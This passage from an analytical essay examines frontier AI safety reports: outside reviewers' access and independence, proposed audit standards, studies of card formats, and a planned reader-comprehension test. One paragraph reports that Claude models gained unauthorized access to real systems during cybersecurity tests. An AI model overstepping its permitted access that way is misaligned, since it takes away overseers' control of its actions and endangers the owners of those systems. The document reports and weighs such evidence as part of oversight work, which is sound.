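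Someone at Google could probably have answered all of this in a few minutes. The most important question for an outside reader is whether the safety case informed the release. If it didn't, the reader can learn little from its strengths and weaknesses about how carefully Google made the decision. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask for an explicit statement of a safety case's purpose and the decision it supports, which would take a sentence or two.

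They also praise Google for publishing the case and the tests behind it, and call the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model. They could find fault with the premise about human oversight only because Google had written it down. Four months' work on a clear public document may be as useful as inside access for testing an argument. But reviewers need inside access to check whether the facts fit the argument, such as how well the monitoring works.

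### Who has access now, and on what terms

The biggest recent change came in October 2026, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff could now use its internal tools and systems much as its own risk assessment team does (covered in Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Anthropic compared the six to resident bank examiners. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

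OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms of these arrangements with those of METR's two autumn reviews.

| Reviewers | What they can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal version of the risk report | METR, but Anthropic could veto or redact |
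| METR on automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | The private report, internal data and interviews | METR, but Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| Six METR staff inside Anthropic | Internal systems, at nearly the level of employees | METR, with no veto for Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions |
| Four groups at OpenAI | Whatever falls within each group's agreed scope | The groups, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

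In its November work, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Without this right, readers might have assumed they were seeing all the important evidence. Every agreement with an outside reviewer should include it, since it reveals none of the company's secrets.

Delays matter because a newer model can come out before the review does. METR published its two reviews of the August report 67 and 83 days after it, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. If a company can also ask for a delay, the review may appear after people have stopped using the model.

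Reviewers with employee-like access to a company's files don't necessarily get access to its models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that outsiders may get: access to the model, information about it, and time. METR had eleven weeks and plenty of information for its November assessment, but it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute could test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, but they had less than a week. Both could be called "outside review", so a system card should state how much model access, information and time the reviewers had.

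Outside auditors will soon join these reviewers. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December, a deadline Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline covers only hiring and sets no date for publishing an audit. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

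In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors use deep access to private information to verify a company's safety claims, and that they examine the whole organisation as well as its models. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet do this. Each published audit would state its level, so readers would be less likely to give a brief check as much credit as a deep investigation.

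### Can readers trust the reviewers?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

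The point about authority is hard to answer, because a bank can't turn its examiners away, whereas Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. The evidence on independence is more mixed. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Its phrase "far from adequate" also suggests that it is willing to criticize bluntly. Friendly relations could still affect which questions METR asks or how readily it gives a company the benefit of the doubt, and readers can't easily detect that when the evidence is redacted.

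Brundage and colleagues suggest rules that would help with any auditor: mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. They also want a body to oversee the auditors. Auditors would still have to use their judgement, but readers would have more reason to trust it.

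### Do inside reviews improve public reports or replace them?

Reviewers can improve reports by prompting corrections, as when METR's criticism led to planned changes in the February report. Preparing for a review can also uncover mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

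Reviewers can also write more plainly than the company. METR's review of the automated research section concluded in one sentence that the risk was low but the models had plausibly crossed the warning threshold, which is clearer than "not yet by a factor of 2". Some evidence will always have to stay private. Brundage and colleagues argue that more public transparency can't create well-founded trust where such evidence is concerned, and that the realistic alternative to an expert reviewer is taking the company's word.

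The opposite worry is that readers will get a trusted reviewer's verdict without the evidence behind it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can "form their own views". Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, thinks companies' current safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. If evaluators published only a verdict, nobody could tell good evaluators from bad ones, and companies could pick the friendliest. Rival developers also learn safety methods from each other mainly through public documents.

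Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. The Hugging Face report included an appendix on its methods but left out the investigators' prompts and code. METR's November assessment was much less open, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

So far the reviews seem to have supplemented public reports rather than replaced them, since Anthropic still publishes very long ones. They have made the verdicts clearer but not much easier to check. The reviews also leave out some of the risks that readers care about most. METR's reviews of the August report cover misalignment and automated research, so they don't help a biosecurity researcher. In that same report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, the kind of problem an inside reviewer could look for.

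When a reviewer finds that a report's public wording gives the wrong impression, the company should also correct the report itself, date the correction and link to the review. Readers of the August report would then see that the speed-up was "about 2, and possibly more", even if they didn't know that METR wrote about it three months later.

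## Have readers been tested, and which formats help them?

Nobody seems to have tested whether readers understand a corrected sentence like that one better than the original. No published study appears to have asked people or language models to answer a fixed set of questions using a frontier system card or framework report, then measured their accuracy or speed. The case for any layout, including a verdict table on the first page, therefore rests on judgement and on studies of other documents.

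### A short card against a full report

In the closest experiment, *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) compared a short card about an AI system's risks and benefits with a more detailed report on the same points. The experiment covered two AI systems for supermarkets. Its 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public, chosen to match the US population by age, sex and race.

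Each participant read about two hypothetical systems, one that recognised shoppers' faces at the checkout and one that read number plates in the car park. They got the card for one and the report for the other, and after each they wrote an email of 50 to 250 words. Developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee for or against the system. Members of the public wrote to the company using the system, either to thank it or to ask it to remove the system. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which document a participant had read, rated every email from 1 to 5.

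| Group | Email rating (report, card) | Average time (report, card) | Usability out of 100 (report, card) | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.2, 3.5 | 7 min 40 s, 6 min 5 s | 59, 67 | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.3, 3.6 | 9 min 55 s, 7 min 24 s | 58, 69 | 58% |
| Public | 1.9, 2.9 | 6 min 34 s, 5 min 26 s | 49, 63 | 70% |

People wrote better emails with the card and finished 17% to 25% sooner. On a standard usability questionnaire, where the average score is about 68, the card scored near average and the report scored poorly.

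The email ratings may make the card look more helpful than it was. To earn a 5, an email needed a clear recommendation and varied arguments about topics such as risks, data, benefits and mitigations. The card has a section on each of these, so a participant could do well by taking one point from each section. The study also had no questions with right answers, so someone who misread a risk but argued well from it might still have got a good rating.

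It is unclear whether the card changed anyone's decision. Participants could support or oppose a system, and emails on either side got almost the same average rating. But the main results don't show whether people supported more systems after reading the card than after reading the report. A regulator would most want to know this before replacing the report with the card.

Some participants thought the card was too simple for complex decisions. One developer worried that "there may be something missing in the big picture", and a compliance expert wanted more guidance on the system's complex aspects. Others complained that the report was wordy and full of jargon. Bogucka and colleagues don't think cards can replace detailed reports, and suggest studying combinations of the two.

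They also describe an earlier study of AI model cards, in which non-experts rated the longer card as harder to understand but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the shorter one. Lower trust may be appropriate, since someone who has read only a summary should be less sure.

Even the compliance experts needed only about ten minutes to read the full report and write their email, while an average system card takes over two hours to read. A summary of a system card could therefore save far more time, but it would have to leave out much more.

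### Three experts and the GPT-5 card

*Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to being a record of experts reading a frontier system card. Two people, one with a background in AI safety and one in machine learning, read its roughly 60 pages and collected every claim about what the model could do or which threats OpenAI had dealt with. A third expert, in safety-critical systems, joined them for about ten hours of meetings over three weeks. They agreed on 74 claims and worked out 22 requirements that the claims seemed meant to satisfy.

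The team had no answer key, so nobody can say how accurately they read the card. But one requirement on their list, that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", looks like a misreading. OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a danger, and a model that does well on tests of it needs more safeguards. The team may only have worded the requirement awkwardly. But if they did misread the card, a policymaker with only an afternoon to read it could easily make the same mistake. OpenAI could probably prevent this by adding one line at the top of the card's self-improvement section to explain that higher scores mean more risk.

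The experts also had to work out for themselves what "safeguard" and "violent attack" meant, though they found definitions of "jailbreak" and "deception" in the card.

### What people ask for in interviews

Other researchers have asked likely readers what they need. *Evaluation Cards* draws on interviews with 12 people between February and April 2026, although the paper elsewhere gives the number as ten. The interviewees came from nine organisations in North America, Europe and Asia, and included evaluators at government agencies and companies and a policy assistant in Europe.

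Nearly all the technical people wanted to know whether they could rerun a test. All the policy people wanted to know whether the developer or someone independent had reported a result. They also wanted clear takeaways, because they have little time to piece together the technical parts. People in both groups had trouble comparing scores from different sources.

For *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and two colleagues interviewed ten experts, including people who design evaluations, write them up, research policy or work on standards. The experts thought that evaluation reports help other auditors more than policymakers, who lack time and technical knowledge and often read only at a high level. This account is partly second-hand because the two interviewees credited with it were a policy researcher and someone who supports evaluation and standards work. Four of the ten wanted the card's contents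 ranked by importance for each kind of reader.

Interviews like these are a good way to learn what readers miss, but they are weak evidence that a new format works. The *Evaluation Cards* team recruited people through its own networks, showed them its own tool and asked what they thought. One interviewee said of the time it saved, "it's huge", but the team didn't time interviewees with and without the tool. The interview guide also had no questions with right answers. The team plans a systematic usability study. The *Audit Cards* interviews helped refine the template, but the paper doesn't test whether readers do better with the finished card.

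People also don't always prefer the format that helps them. In the supermarket study, the developers' emails scored more than a point higher with the card, but only 58% of the developers preferred it. A company that asked its engineers which format they liked could have chosen the worse one.

### One test result in four formats

The invented biology trial, with 20 people in each group, shows what each proposed format would change.

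A one-page verdict table would give the trial one row:

| Risk | Verdict | Main evidence | Safeguard | Remaining risk | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | Below the threshold (success at least doubles) | 9 of 20 succeeded with the model, 6 of 20 without | Filter stopped 98 of 100 harmful requests | Low | p. 31 |

A reader gets the answer in seconds. Printing counts also helps people who are less comfortable with numbers, since they understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%", according to research cited by Bogucka and colleagues. Most readers who aren't statisticians wouldn't notice that the trial was small, so the row also needs a few plain words, such as "too few people to rule out a doubling".

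An Evaluation Card has two views of the same record. The default summary view briefly describes what a test measures, its main caveat and who it is for. It also shows, in plain language, who reported the score and whether anyone documented how the model was prompted. The research view shows exactly which settings are missing, such as the limit on the length of the model's answers, and how the set-up differed from other people's.

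These cards are most useful when several groups have run the same test. *Evaluation Cards* lists GPT-5 scores on one mathematics benchmark ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%, depending on who reported them. But 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in its database have results from only one party. The cards would also do little for the invented trial. Their automatic checks look for missing model settings and for disagreements between scores, and the second check ignores random variation. A reader of either view could miss that the trial had only 20 people in each group, unless the caveat mentioned it.

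An Audit Card describes the people and process behind a result under six headings: who did the work, what they evaluated, how, with what access and resources, under what terms, and who reviewed it. Evaluators also use it to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. For the invented trial, the reader would learn who ran it, who paid them, and why they think a harmless task is a fair substitute for making a pathogen, and would see the small sample listed as a limitation.

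The card would also give an expiry condition, for example that the result no longer applies once the developer has trained the model further. *Audit Cards* scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, and none of them had one. Because new model versions come out every few weeks, this would be one of the card's most useful lines.

Tracing claims takes more work. Someone splits the verdict into separate claims and writes down what supports each one:

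| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The model raises success less than 2-fold | 9 of 20 against 6 of 20 | Too few people to rule out a doubling |
| The harmless task is about as hard as making a pathogen | None given | The verdict depends on an untested assumption |
| The filter prevents misuse | It stopped 98 of 100 harmful requests | One trick might work again and again |
| The remaining risk is low | The three claims above | It fails if any one of them is badly wrong |

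Of the four formats, only this one would lead a reader to all the weak points of the invented verdict. Khuu and colleagues found a similar gap in the real GPT-5 card, where OpenAI discusses chemical and biological dangers together. When they traced the two separately, they found that the chemical side rested on a single threshold assessment plus the safeguards, while the biological side had three further lines of argument. Half of all the evidence on both sides was about safeguards. Someone who read "biological and chemical" as one well-supported verdict would have missed how little support the chemical part had.

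Developers could do some of this tracing themselves. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) sorts safety claims into five types and lists the evidence readers need for each. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a public registry that gives every claim in a system card its own identifier and links it to the evidence. A later audit could then revise one claim without anyone rewriting the card. Readers of the Claude Fable 5 card could have used such a registry to see that Anthropic had since raised its rating of the model's alignment risk.

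Outsiders can't test some claims even when they have a complete trace. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) identified 56 safety claims in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and judged that 29 could be tested by prompting the model. For most of the others, readers depend on evidence from the company or from reviewers with inside access.

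### How a good format can still mislead

A summary can make a doubtful verdict look settled. If the row for the invented trial contained only "below the threshold" and "low", a busy reader would reasonably stop there and repeat both. The safest rule is to print the main reservation in the same cell as the verdict, so that people copy them together.

Writers can also fill in headings without thinking. In July 2024, only about 14% of some 450,000 model cards on Hugging Face described any risks, and nearly all of those descriptions were copied from other cards. Frontier developers write far more than that, but a team that has to fill in a long form two days before a release faces the same temptation. *Audit Cards* acknowledges that thorough reporting takes time, which evaluators often lack, and that a card's structure doesn't guarantee that its contents are true.

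Scoring how well developers fill in the forms can make this worse. Under the *Audit Cards* scheme, an evaluation report gets full marks for review if it says that nobody reviewed the work and justifies the lack of review. That is a reasonable way to measure openness, but someone who saw only the mark would assume that a review had taken place. The *Evaluation Cards* team worries about "safetywashing", in which developers present complete documentation as proof of good testing. For this reason they give no letter grades, though they publish a completeness score for each benchmark.

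*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) offers a partial answer. It scores a public safety claim from 0 to 4 in each of eight categories, such as the threat, the evidence and the remaining risk, and separately rates confidence in the evidence as high, medium or low. A well-described claim with mostly secret evidence would get a good score and a low confidence label. But the label depends mainly on how public the methods are and whether outsiders have challenged them, so the invented trial could earn "medium" with its 20 people per group, and the reader would still have to notice the sample size. Samadi demonstrates the method on a passage from OpenAI's framework but hasn't tested it on readers.

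Developers can also adapt their wording to whatever a format checks. *The Evaluation Differential* warns that they may weaken a claim to avoid having it overturned, and that readers would have to notice the change. It proposes publishing the original and restated claims side by side, which would have been useful when Google changed its biology threshold between August and November 2025.

Many people will skip all these formats and ask a language model for a summary. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) gives one reason to be careful with this approach. Language models' scores for AI safety documents differed from human experts' scores by an average of 1 to 2 points on a 5-point scale, while the experts mostly agreed with one another. The researchers recommend using models to draft summaries for people to check. They suspect the models lacked worked examples or a detailed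 scoring guide, so better instructions might close much of the gap.

Looking up a verdict is also easier than scoring a whole document, and current models are probably good at it. The greater risk is that a model's summary omits a qualification that changes the meaning, such as "as a precaution" or "on an earlier version". Readers can reduce that risk by asking the model for the page and exact sentence behind each answer, then checking the two or three that matter most.

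### A feasible reader test

A test of real safety reports would need no new technology and not much money. The organisers could take one recent report from each of four developers, save copies so that later edits don't affect the results, and ask the same ten questions about each:

1. Did the developer conclude that the model had reached its threshold for biological weapons?
2. Did it reach that conclusion about cyberattacks?
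3. If the model crossed any line, was it a capability threshold or only an early warning?
4. What did the model score on the main biology test, and what did people score?
5. How many people, questions or runs produced that result?
6. Did the developer test the released version, and were the safeguards on?
7. Which safeguards protect against biological misuse?
8. How does the developer rate the remaining biological risk, and where are its reasons?
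9. Who outside the company tested biological risk before release?
10. What result would have changed the biology verdict?

Twenty-four readers would be convenient because four reports can be read in 24 orders, so each reader could take a different one. Varying the order matters because people will get faster once they know the questions. Each report would also come first for six readers, whose answers would show how it works for a newcomer. The readers could be eight biosecurity researchers, eight policy staff and eight engineers. They would have 40 minutes per report, use an ordinary text search but no AI, and give a page or section for every answer. Software would record the time they spent on each question.

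Two people would write the answer key separately, quoting the passage behind every answer, and then send it to the developers for correction. The key should accept an answer that a developer knows from internal records only if the public documents also contain it. If the organisers and a company can't agree on what the company's report means, the passage is unclear. The organisers should publish the disagreement and leave that question out of the report's score.

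For some questions, the right answer will be "the report doesn't say", so readers need that option and a separate one for "I couldn't find it". The first is correct only if the information appears nowhere in the report.

The organisers should count wrong answers and answers not found separately. Suppose readers of one report get seven of ten answers right on average and can't find the other three, while readers of another get seven right and three wrong. Both reports score 70%, but the second is worse because its readers leave with false beliefs and don't know to keep looking. The first company needs to move its results or link to them better, and the second needs to reword them.

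To compare formats, the organisers could add a one-page verdict table to two of each reader's four reports, chosen at random. If the table helps, readers should find more answers in less time. If it oversimplifies, they should make more mistakes on questions 5, 6 and 10, which depend on details that summaries tend to omit. The organisers could later test the other formats the same way.

Each report would get 240 answers. If readers got 70% right, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points if every answer were independent, and perhaps 8 in practice, because a careful reader does well on many questions. The test could detect a 20-point gap between two reports but not a 5-point one. The reading would take 64 hours in total and cost $9,600 at $150 an hour. Writing the answer key and getting four companies to agree on it would probably take longer than the test itself.

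Most of the ten questions test whether people can find and read a result, but a decision-maker needs more than that. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes judging people's grasp of a safety case by whether they can explain it, reason with it, make predictions from it and challenge it. Question 10 partly tests this. Its answer for the invented trial is that 12 of 20 people would have had to succeed with the model if the other group's result stayed at 6, and a reader who can work that out has understood the threshold. The organisers could add a short interview in which readers name the weakest step in the developer's argument, but they would have to grade it by judgement.

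Language models could take the same test for a few dollars, with the same answer key and rule about citing a page. Their scores would show which kinds of question people can safely give them. Organisers should test each model several times and check whether it does worse on its own developer's report.

Developers might respond by putting the ten answers on the first page of every report. This would mostly help readers, as long as the answers matched the evidence in the rest of the report. In later rounds, the organisers could replace two or three questions without warning to see whether companies had made the whole report easier to use or only the first page.
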